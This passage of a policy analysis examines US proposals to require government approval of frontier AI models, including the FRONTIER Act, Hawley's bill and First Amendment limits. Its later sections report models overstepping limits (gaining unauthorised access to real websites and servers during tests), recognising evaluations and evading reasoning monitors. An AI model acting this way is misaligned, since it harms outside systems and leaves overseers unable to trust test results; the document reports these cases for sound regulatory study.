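The executive order does not require any agency to disclose which models it reviews, how long each review takes or what it decides. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments. The public therefore depends on companies and officials to volunteer details of any review of later releases such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

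## Proposals to write approval of frontier AI into law

When the US government restricted frontier models in 2026, it used powers Congress had created for other purposes. Several proposals would create a power designed for AI. Many of them use the word "licence" or "permit", but most would have the regulator assess only whether a model is safe enough, which makes them approval regulation without a public interest test.

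### Two gates borrowed from aviation

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) offers one of the most detailed designs. It adapts the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) procedure for certifying a new type of aircraft, and applies it only to models whose training would use more than a set amount of computation. The developer must get approval before the training run and again before deployment.

At the first gate, the developer and the regulator agree on the details of the model, a training timetable, and safety and security measures. The developer also estimates how the model's abilities will grow during training. The regulator then monitors the training run, so if it approved the project based on a poor forecast, it should find out before the run ends.

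During training, the developer and the regulator draw up a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one. The developer runs the experiments on the finished model, and the regulator checks the results. A model that meets every requirement passes the second gate. Its developer then receives a document stating how it may deploy the model and what precautions it must keep taking after deployment.

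This list gives the developer a fixed target before the model is finished, as a rule would, but the target applies to that model alone, as a judgement would. Two developers could negotiate different lists for similar models, and the one with more experience of the regulator might get the easier list. Close cooperation can also go wrong, as it did when the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

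Salvador identifies five difficulties:

- A developer might use a model without approval, especially inside its own company, where the regulator would struggle to notice.
- It is hard to write a complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for release.
- Existing tests cannot reliably show that a model meets such requirements.
- The amount of computation may become a poor guide to which models are dangerous.
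- The process could cost developers so much time and money that it holds back useful work.

The comparison with aircraft is weakest on the second and third points. The FAA can require a wing to survive one and a half times the greatest load expected in service because engineers understand well how wings break, but nobody can yet set a similar margin for a model's tendency to deceive its operators.

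The regulator Salvador proposes would certify a model's safety and leave the developer and its customers to judge the model's value. A model that failed any requirement would stay off the market, however useful it was.

### Who has to justify what

The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale come closer to a public interest test in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024). They would make high-risk AI unlawful by default. Before deployment, the developer would have to prove that its system was secure, accurate, free of discrimination, appropriate and open to correction. To judge whether a system was appropriate, the regulator would have to examine its purpose, which a pure safety check would ignore. For example, an employer might have an accurate and secure tool for reading job applicants' emotions but be unable to show a legitimate reason for using it. The developer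 would not, however, have to show that the system's benefits to society outweighed its harms. Malgieri and Pasquale focus more on harm to the people AI systems judge, such as job applicants and borrowers, than on catastrophes caused by frontier models.

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model law called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the most powerful systems while leaving most AI alone. Permit reviews would have focused on "major security risks", including a permanent loss of human control over AI, so they would have been mainly safety checks.

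ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposed three safety licences in *A Narrow Path* (2024). Developers would need one to train a model above a threshold, operators of large data centres would need another, and companies would need a third to build a new application on an approved model. The data centre licence would make evasion harder, because an unlicensed developer would also have to find an operator willing to break the law.

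*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes using access to chips, which a government could stop a company from accumulating in large numbers unless it accepted oversight. Before a training run, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. At release, the regulator could order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Approval again depends on whether the risks are low enough, and the developer does not have to show any public benefit.

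Regulators have good reasons to leave benefits out of approval decisions. Officials have no special talent for predicting which products will prove valuable, and a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model presumably expects people to want it. Safety is also easier to define than the public interest. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is hard to do sensibly without knowing what society gets in return. Suppose one model could speed up cancer research and another is slightly better than its competitors at writing advertisements. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a regulator that looked only at safety would have to treat them alike.

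### What Congress has in front of it

Five American proposals were under discussion in late 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) comes from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter plan in September 2026, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A group of senators has been negotiating another bill, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft.

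The FRONTIER Act has two rows in the table because it separates the regular assessment of developers from the government's power to stop a model.

| Proposal | What triggers review | Stage | Who must prove what | Standard | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | An "advanced" AI system | Before deployment | Developer must join federal testing and supply what officials request | Taking part, with no pass mark | None for finishing a test | None specified |
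| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development | Development and deployment | New agency would decide | "Safe and secure"; ban on superintelligence | Pause until the agency has rules in place | None in the sponsors' summary |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment | Very large developer | Ongoing | Developer must satisfy a private evaluator | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Response to an evaluator's new warning within 7 days | Not applicable, since the evaluator issues no licence |
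| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Signs of imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use or deployment | Commerce secretary must show adequate evidence | Imminent catastrophic risk | First order lapses within 45 days | Commerce Department hearing, then federal court |
| Senate draft | Most capable models | Release | Developer might have to show reasonable precautions | Duty to design against catastrophic risk | None reported | Federal court |
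| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat of great harm | Release or use | Commerce Department must persuade a judge | More than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Evaluator reports a threat within 72 hours | Court involved from the start |

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals. Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee when he introduced it in September 2025. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, the bill-tracking site LegiScan listed it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*). Saxena reported on 17 September that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills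 Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

### Testing without a pass mark

Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials on request, including a model's code, training data and parameters. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

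The programme would include attacks by testers as skilled as real adversaries, and each developer would receive a report on its model's risks. But the bill doesn't set a result that a model must achieve. A developer could cooperate fully, learn that its model was dangerous and release it anyway. Permission to release would therefore depend on the developer's cooperation, though the government would still get more information about the model than any agency can demand under the 2026 executive order.

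Under Hawley's bill, testing would be a step towards stronger oversight. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, covering areas such as licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. As with sandboxes, gathering evidence first could lead to a better standard, but dangerous models could reach the public while Congress considers the recommendation.

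The bill also sets no deadline for the tests. If the Energy Department fell behind, a developer that had supplied everything required could argue that it had complied and was free to release its model, while officials could argue that taking part means waiting for the results. A developer that released its model and turned out to be wrong could face penalties of $1 million a day.

### A public interest test without a licence

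The FRONTIER Act contains the clearest public interest test of the five. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough protection to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test is nearly the same as the decision rule *B* > *p* × *H*.

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm by helping with a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or by escaping control. Smaller incidents don't count, even if they are common, so a hundred incidents that each killed ten people would fall outside the definition. The bill has no comparably precise definition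 of the benefits to be weighed against these risks, and it doesn't specify whether a developer's profit counts or only gains to other people.

Government officials would not routinely apply this test. Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new one and report serious incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "very large" developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess its safety practices continuously. Developers classed only as "large" would face a lighter audit of whether they follow the safety framework they chose, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation. Only very large developers would have an outsider judge whether their practices are good enough.

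A developer counts as "very large" if, over three years, it has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on developing AI. The "large" category requires revenue above $50 million. A company that raised $20 billion from investors and trained a powerful model without selling anything would fall into neither category, although its model could be as dangerous as a competitor's.

The sponsors' summary includes no requirement that the evaluator agree before a model is released. If the evaluator finds that its earlier conclusions no longer hold, the developer has seven days to describe its planned response, and the evaluator has another seven to state whether that response is adequate. The Commerce Department receives both documents. If the evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

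The secretary can then issue an emergency order to suspend the model's development, internal use or deployment. The standard changes from whether benefits outweigh risks to whether a catastrophic risk is "present or impending". A project worth $20 billion to society, with a 1-in-100 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, would clearly fail the comparison of benefits and risks, but the secretary could suspend it only by finding the danger imminent. If the harm might take five years to appear, the model could stay on sale despite the evaluator's objection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, makes the related criticism that the government would see a great deal but could act only on large events.

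The sponsors may have separated the two standards on purpose. A private evaluator can give an opinion on benefits without blocking a product, while a government official can block one only on narrow grounds. This separation protects developers from an official who just dislikes a model. It also means the bill does not create case-by-case public interest approval, although it contains most of the necessary language.

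Because each developer hires its own evaluator, evaluators could face the same pressure as commercial ethics boards to please their clients. The bill requires them to get a licence, prove their independence and disclose their funding. They could lose the licence if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had warned the developer and it had ignored them. GAO would report every year on whether they remained independent. But the bill also protects evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, including evaluators whose only fault was carelessness. Few firms might take the work without that protection, since one mistake could bankrupt them, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main incentive for evaluators to be careful.

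### How an emergency order would work

The commerce secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement before a technical assessment was complete. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the department would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to share the evidence and show that it was adequate.

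A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest. To continue the restriction, the secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

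This procedure would have given Anthropic the written explanation it lacked in June 2026, because every order must describe the source of the danger, the conditions for lifting the restriction, and any change the developer could make to resolve the problem. But Anthropic might not have got Fable 5 back sooner. The government lifted its controls after 18 days, and under the bill courts normally could not review a provisional order for up to 45 days.

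The bill might also have weakened Anthropic's argument that other AI models could find the same software flaws. It excludes risks from information already available in similar form, but only if that information is available from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). This prevents developers from excusing their own models on the grounds that other models provide the same information. It could also lead the secretary to suspend a model whose removal would make little difference, unless officials accepted that the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

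The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A court would refuse to enforce any other order on those grounds. But the export-control letter relied partly on the danger of foreign military intelligence services using the models, and a future administration might give that reason instead to avoid the new procedure.

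Political influence would remain possible, because one cabinet secretary could decide without anyone else's agreement. The secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders with any necessary redactions. But the secretary would not have to publish a provisional order that lapses, so the public could learn the least about the shortest restrictions.

### Asking a judge first

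Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that senators were considering a different route, a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. Developers would then supply evidence only on request.

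A bill under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block some releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies could challenge such a decision in federal court and that negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. The negotiators, led on the Republican side by Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts. At the end of September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House,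 Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge decide from the start whether to suspend a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington for a suspension. The judge could grant it only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

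These thresholds closely match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the government would have to win in court before the model went offline. A dangerous model might stay available for ten days if a judge took that long to understand the evidence, whereas a harmless one might be unavailable for 45 days if the commerce secretary acts first. The better choice depends partly on which mistake is easier to undo. As in June, that favours acting first when officials have strong evidence. Going to court need not take ten days, though, because a judge can issue a temporary order within hours in an emergency.

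Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design after its experience in June. It told The News International that the draft was consistent with its published policy framework and called the policies "sensible". The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rule stops a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator the next year.

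### A pause until the regulator is ready

A proposal by Sanders and Casar would halt advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence. People who broke the rules could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

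The pause would put the agency in a strong position, since developers would have a strong reason to help it start work. However, opponents of AI could prolong the pause by slowing the agency down. A president could extend it for years by failing to appoint the agency's leaders, and the sponsors' summary mentions no date on which development could resume without those appointments.

The definition of superintelligence causes another difficulty. It covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that might include models already on sale. If it did, their developers would never reach the approval stage, because the ban applies regardless of any safety case or evidence of public benefit. The sponsors would probably reply that no benefit could justify the risk of losing control of such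 a system. That position is coherent, but it means Congress would decide once for the whole class instead of letting a regulator judge each case.

### When a licence becomes a prior restraint

Any American approval law would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of penalising them afterwards. Requiring a licence to speak is one form of prior restraint. If releasing an AI model counts as speech, requiring approval before release could be unconstitutional.

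The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the answer to differ between parts of a model. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in a form that other people can read and discuss, but probably not a model's trillions of parameters, because nobody communicates by reading them. Text that a person creates with a model probably counts as that person's speech, even if the model has no rights of its own. The public also has a right to receive information, which gives users as well as developers a reason to challenge a restriction.

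Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume strong protection and to write laws that would survive it. They argue that a licensing system can be constitutional if it includes four safeguards:

1. The law gives clear standards for approving or refusing an application.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

A broad public interest test has most trouble with the First Amendment requirement that officials follow clear standards when they license speech. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on public property. The Court objected that the mayor could refuse a permit just by stating that "it is not in the public interest". In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), it reversed a civil rights leader's conviction for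 marching without a permit. The city could refuse permits for reasons as broad as public welfare, morals or convenience, which officials could easily use to silence people they disagreed with.

In a case closer to AI, Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence in the 1990s to publish the source code of an encryption program online. Officials decided case by case whether publication would be consistent with national security and foreign policy. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against the system because it gave officials too much discretion, set no firm time limit and allowed no proper judicial review. The decision is not binding precedent, since the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government loosened the rules in the meantime. But it shows how a judge might react to a frontier AI licence with a similarly open standard.

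### Why benefits are harder to defend than dangers

Courts review a law more strictly if it targets the content of speech. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. A law that does not target content faces intermediate scrutiny, under which it need only be substantially related to an important interest.

A test of whether a model can break into a hospital's computers mostly measures what the model can do, but assessing its benefit to the public would often require officials to judge the value of its output. They might have to decide whether a model that writes political satire is worth as much as one that tutors children. If a law let officials refuse a licence because they thought a model's output had little value, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny and might well strike down the law.

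Safety tests do not completely avoid the problem. Mark and Scher acknowledge that checking whether a model gives instructions for biological weapons requires examining its text, so a court might see the test as a restriction on content. They also note that safety training can have unexpected effects on a model, such as changing its political leanings. A developer could then argue that a test supposedly about weapons had altered lawful speech.

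Mark and Scher still think the government could win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even when the help was training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a similar argument could support controls on models that help people make biological weapons, though a judge might find the danger of AI escaping human control too speculative.

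Mark and Scher also cite cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software because of what it did, including tools for bypassing copy protection and files for making untraceable guns. These cases help the government, but they involved software with a narrow purpose, whereas a chatbot can discuss almost any subject. A court could accept controls on such software and still reject a licensing requirement for chatbots. Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous models, and other lawyers may be less confident in the legal argument.

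Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by requiring the government to prove first that a model creates a serious danger of a kind listed in the law. The developer could then argue that the model's benefits justify the danger. Officials could still decide arbitrarily which benefits were large enough, but no developer would lose a licence merely because officials considered its model useless, or have to prove the value of harmless speech.

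### Does the law for broadcasters help?

American law already applies a public interest test to speech, since the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio and television stations according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld that standard, rejecting claims that it was too vague and violated the First Amendment.

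The Court's reason was that radio frequencies are limited. If two nearby stations use the same one, listeners may hear neither, so the government has to choose between applicants. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Court relied on the same scarcity to uphold a rule requiring broadcasters to cover public issues fairly.

AI models do not interfere with each other the way radio signals do. A million people can use one company's model without making another company's stop working. Developers do compete for chips and electricity, but newspapers compete for paper and printers and don't need a licence to publish. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to extend the weaker protection of broadcasting to the internet, and a frontier model delivered over the internet would probably be treated the same way. The broadcasting cases show that judges will accept the words "public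 interest", but not that they would accept such a test for speech that needs no share of a limited resource.

The other constitutional objection is that an approval law could hand legislative power to an agency. The Constitution gives that power to Congress, so Congress can't tell an agency to do whatever it thinks best and must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has applied this requirement leniently for most of the past century and has upheld several laws that told agencies to act in the public interest.

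*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) kept that generous approach. The FCC charges telecommunications companies to fund affordable service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Consumers' Research, a conservative group, argued that Congress had set no real limit on how much the FCC could collect. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The law described whom the programme should help and which services it could pay for, and the majority read the requirement to raise "sufficient" funds as a limit on the charges.

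This decision makes a court less likely to strike down a public interest test for AI as an excessive delegation of power. Congress could lower the risk further by making the AI law as detailed as the telecommunications law, naming the harms a regulator may consider and saying whose benefits count, instead of using the phrase "public interest" alone. The decision does little to resolve the First Amendment objection, because the FCC was charging phone companies to fund a service, not deciding what anyone could say.

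Mark and Scher warn that courts expect Congress to authorise explicitly any agency power of great economic and political importance. A new statute could meet this requirement, but an agency that stretched an old one, as the Commerce Department arguably did in June 2026, might not.

### Safeguards that would help in court

Narrow criteria are the most valuable protection, and the FRONTIER Act applies them to the government's greatest power, which is suspending a model. To use it, an official must find a defined kind of catastrophe, not a general conflict with the public interest. Evaluators use a looser comparison of benefits and risks, but their opinions don't stop a release. A court might scrutinize that comparison more closely if the government began punishing developers for failing it.

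Deadlines prevent officials from refusing an application by ignoring it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system of film censorship partly because a cinema could wait too long for a court's decision. It required the censor to approve a film within a short, fixed time or go to court to stop it. Anthropic's draft is closest to this procedure because only a judge could suspend a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might have to wait 45 days before challenging the evidence for an order, although it could immediately challenge the law itself as unconstitutional. If a court considered a model's release fully protected speech, it might find 45 days too long. Hawley's bill has no testing deadline and no appeal, but it also sets no pass mark, which gives officials less opportunity to censor.

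A law that treats all content alike may not need all of these safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court let a city require permits for large gatherings in its parks without following the full *Freedman* procedure, but it still required adequate standards for officials and court review of their decisions. An AI licence that depended only on security against theft might also be exempt from the full procedure.

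Prompt review by a judge will be difficult when the evidence is classified. If the NSA's hacking tests led to a refusal, the developer would need to see the results to contest it properly, but the government has reason to keep them secret. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to hold a hearing and give the developer all the information behind an order there, with no obvious exception for secret information. Congress could let lawyers and experts with security clearances examine such evidence for the developer, as some American courts already do in national security cases.

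## Does frontier AI meet the conditions that approval needs?

Approval works for drugs partly because of what drugs and drug companies are like. Carpenter and Ezell turn this into a set of conditions that any similar system needs:

- The regulator can identify the product. For drugs, it is a particular molecule.
- The regulator knows which companies make such products.
- Tests can find the likely harms and measure how often they happen.
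- The regulator can see whether a company has run the tests.
- Companies can't easily develop or sell a product in secret. Insurers, for example, rarely pay for unapproved drugs.
- The industry has few enough companies to watch, and professionals such as doctors help to enforce the rules.

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell thought frontier AI might not yet meet these conditions. The two main obstacles they saw were enforcing the rules and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They considered neither permanent, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop.

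### A product that keeps changing

A developer may change a frontier model every few weeks, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same from its first trial to the pharmacy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update that changed two models but kept their names. Later that month, the company released GPT-6.1 Terra and published its safety results in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which adds to a different model's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards). Four days later, the company released a version for the life sciences, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

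A regulator would have to decide whether these were three new products or three variants of old ones. The answer could matter a great deal for Rosalind, because extra training in biology might add danger in a field where the general model had already passed. OpenAI did run biological tests on Rosalind, but under an approval law someone would have to decide when new tests were compulsory. When an aircraft is modified, aviation regulators certify the modification instead of the whole aircraft. That works less well for a model, because retraining it for one task can alter its behaviour in others.

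Customers can also change models by retraining them, connecting them to tools or running many copies together. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that some models also perform better with more computing time per question, so the same parameters can be more or less dangerous depending on the user's budget.

This weakens the usual way of deciding which models to review, counting the operations in the training run. A California bill, vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Earlier that month OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at programming but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what the count should include. A developer that uses one model to write training data for another, or restarts a run that failed halfway, could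 choose whichever method of counting keeps its model exempt.

If a law regulated models based directly on their dangerous abilities, a developer that looked for such an ability and found it would bring its own model under regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, concludes that drug-style approval suits particular applications better than the general models they are built on. A tool that reads chest scans has a purpose, a group of patients and an error rate, so a regulator can check both its safety and its benefit. Nobody can list in advance everything that could go wrong with a general model. Its developer also might not make any specific claim about its benefits, which would leave a regulator without evidence for that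 half of a public interest test.

Approving only applications of AI would miss many of the dangers that led people to propose approval for frontier AI. If training produces a model that deceives its users, a hospital that buys it has little chance of noticing. A regulator would probably need to check the model itself for the most serious dangers before approving it, and leave ordinary errors to the agencies that already regulate hospitals, banks or cars.

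### Known companies, private tests

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition that firms be identifiable. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, far fewer than the number of drug companies. Identifying everyone who adapts a frontier model is much harder. Carpenter and Ezell note that businesses adapting these models may make changes that affect safety without having the developer's expertise or private information about the model. AI Now adds that Walmart would count as an AI company if the term covered every company that builds an AI system for its own use.

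Large training runs are hard to hide completely because they need big data centres. The companies that supply the computing power can often see that a run is happening and could report it. They would find it harder to see what a developer does with the finished model.

Testing is even less visible. Developers run most tests on their own computers and choose what to publish. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI gave "barely any details" about its internal test of how often GPT-6 Astra makes things up, and didn't state the number of test items. Readers need that number to judge the result. If a model makes no errors in 30 trials, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. After 3,000 trials without an error, the plausible maximum is about 0.1%.

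Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish tests after it has approved a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of those promises. AI Now concludes that a regulator has the most power just before a product reaches the market, because the company can't earn anything from it without permission.

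### Incidents before the release gate

That lesson favours requiring approval at release, but several incidents in 2026 happened before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, so some of its targets were real.

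One of these cases, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, while collecting records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. A regulator that relied on developers to report incidents would have waited seven months to learn of this one, and might have waited longer if no outsider had asked for the records.

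In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. It also stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

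OpenAI had a similar problem. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a network misconfiguration in September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it improved its security.

None of these incidents did great harm, and better containment might have prevented most of them. But a release gate cannot stop a model from acting on outside systems before its developer applies for release. Requiring more tests could create more opportunities for accidents. Having a government run the tests would not remove the danger, since the UK's AI Security Institute also reported an incident while testing Claude Mythos 5.

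A regulator could use different tools at different stages. Before training, when there is no model to assess, it could require secure networks and monitoring, which don't require predicting what the model will be able to do. It could require tests for dangerous abilities before internal deployment, and leave the full comparison of benefits and risks until release. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would apply its safety standards to internal use as well as release, because a model can develop dangerous abilities inside a company before the public sees it.

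Some campaigners would reverse the order of the stages. Lorica describes proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a developer could use a model for its own research. Public use might reveal common faults but, as Lorica points out, it may not show what happens when a model gets access to a developer's training systems. This order would also expose the public to the model's risks first.

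### When a model can recognise a test

Frontier models sometimes show signs of recognising that they are being tested, which a pill in a clinical trial cannot do. Volkswagen's diesel cars could also detect an emissions test, and ran more cleanly during it, but Volkswagen had programmed them to do so. Frontier models can show these signs without anyone having programmed them to recognise tests.

Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such signs in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but took the result as an urgent reason to make its tests more realistic. The evaluation company Apollo Research later found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 (Forkast). Apollo warned that the newer model might be just as aware of the tests but mention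 it less often.

In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects later Astra models to always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. This forecast is based on two models, but OpenAI's results suggest that a safety test can become less informative as models improve.

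Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task out of 100, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only one test out of 1,000, a tenfold underestimate. Running ten times as many tests would reduce the random error, but the estimate would still be ten times too low.

This makes some impressive results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the targets it is permitted to attack. OpenAI designed the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers get, went beyond its permitted target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, or better at recognising this kind of test, or both. A few days after the launch, OpenAI updated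 its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Testing is still useful, especially when a model fails a safety test. A model that breaks into a well-defended test system can do so whether or not it recognised the test. A pass is weaker evidence, because the model might behave differently elsewhere or the testers might have missed the best way to bring out its abilities. Tests can therefore justify refusing approval more easily than granting it, which is awkward for a system that has to approve most projects to be useful.

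More realistic tests should help. OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and such tasks should be harder for a model to tell apart from real work. Researchers can also study a model's internal workings, which depends less on how the model behaves. But a regulator can't yet treat a good result from either method as equivalent to a successful phase 3 trial.

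### When estimates differ by a factor of 200

Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for. They can measure liver damage, for example, and estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter and Ezell think that some AI risks involve what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where people can describe an event but cannot give it a probability. There may also be dangers that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare testers who try to provoke bad behaviour from AI systems with the officials who ran stress tests on American finance before 2008 and did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

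The earlier example of a project worth $20 billion to society that might cause $10 trillion of harm breaks even at a 1-in-500 chance of disaster. If serious experts put the chance anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50, the project passes the rule *B* > *p* × *H* at the lowest estimate and fails it at the highest. The outcome can then depend on how the two estimates are combined.

| Estimate used | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Decision |
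|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Approve |
| Geometric mean | About 1 in 700 | $14 billion | Approve |
| Ordinary average | About 1 in 100 | $100 billion | Refuse |
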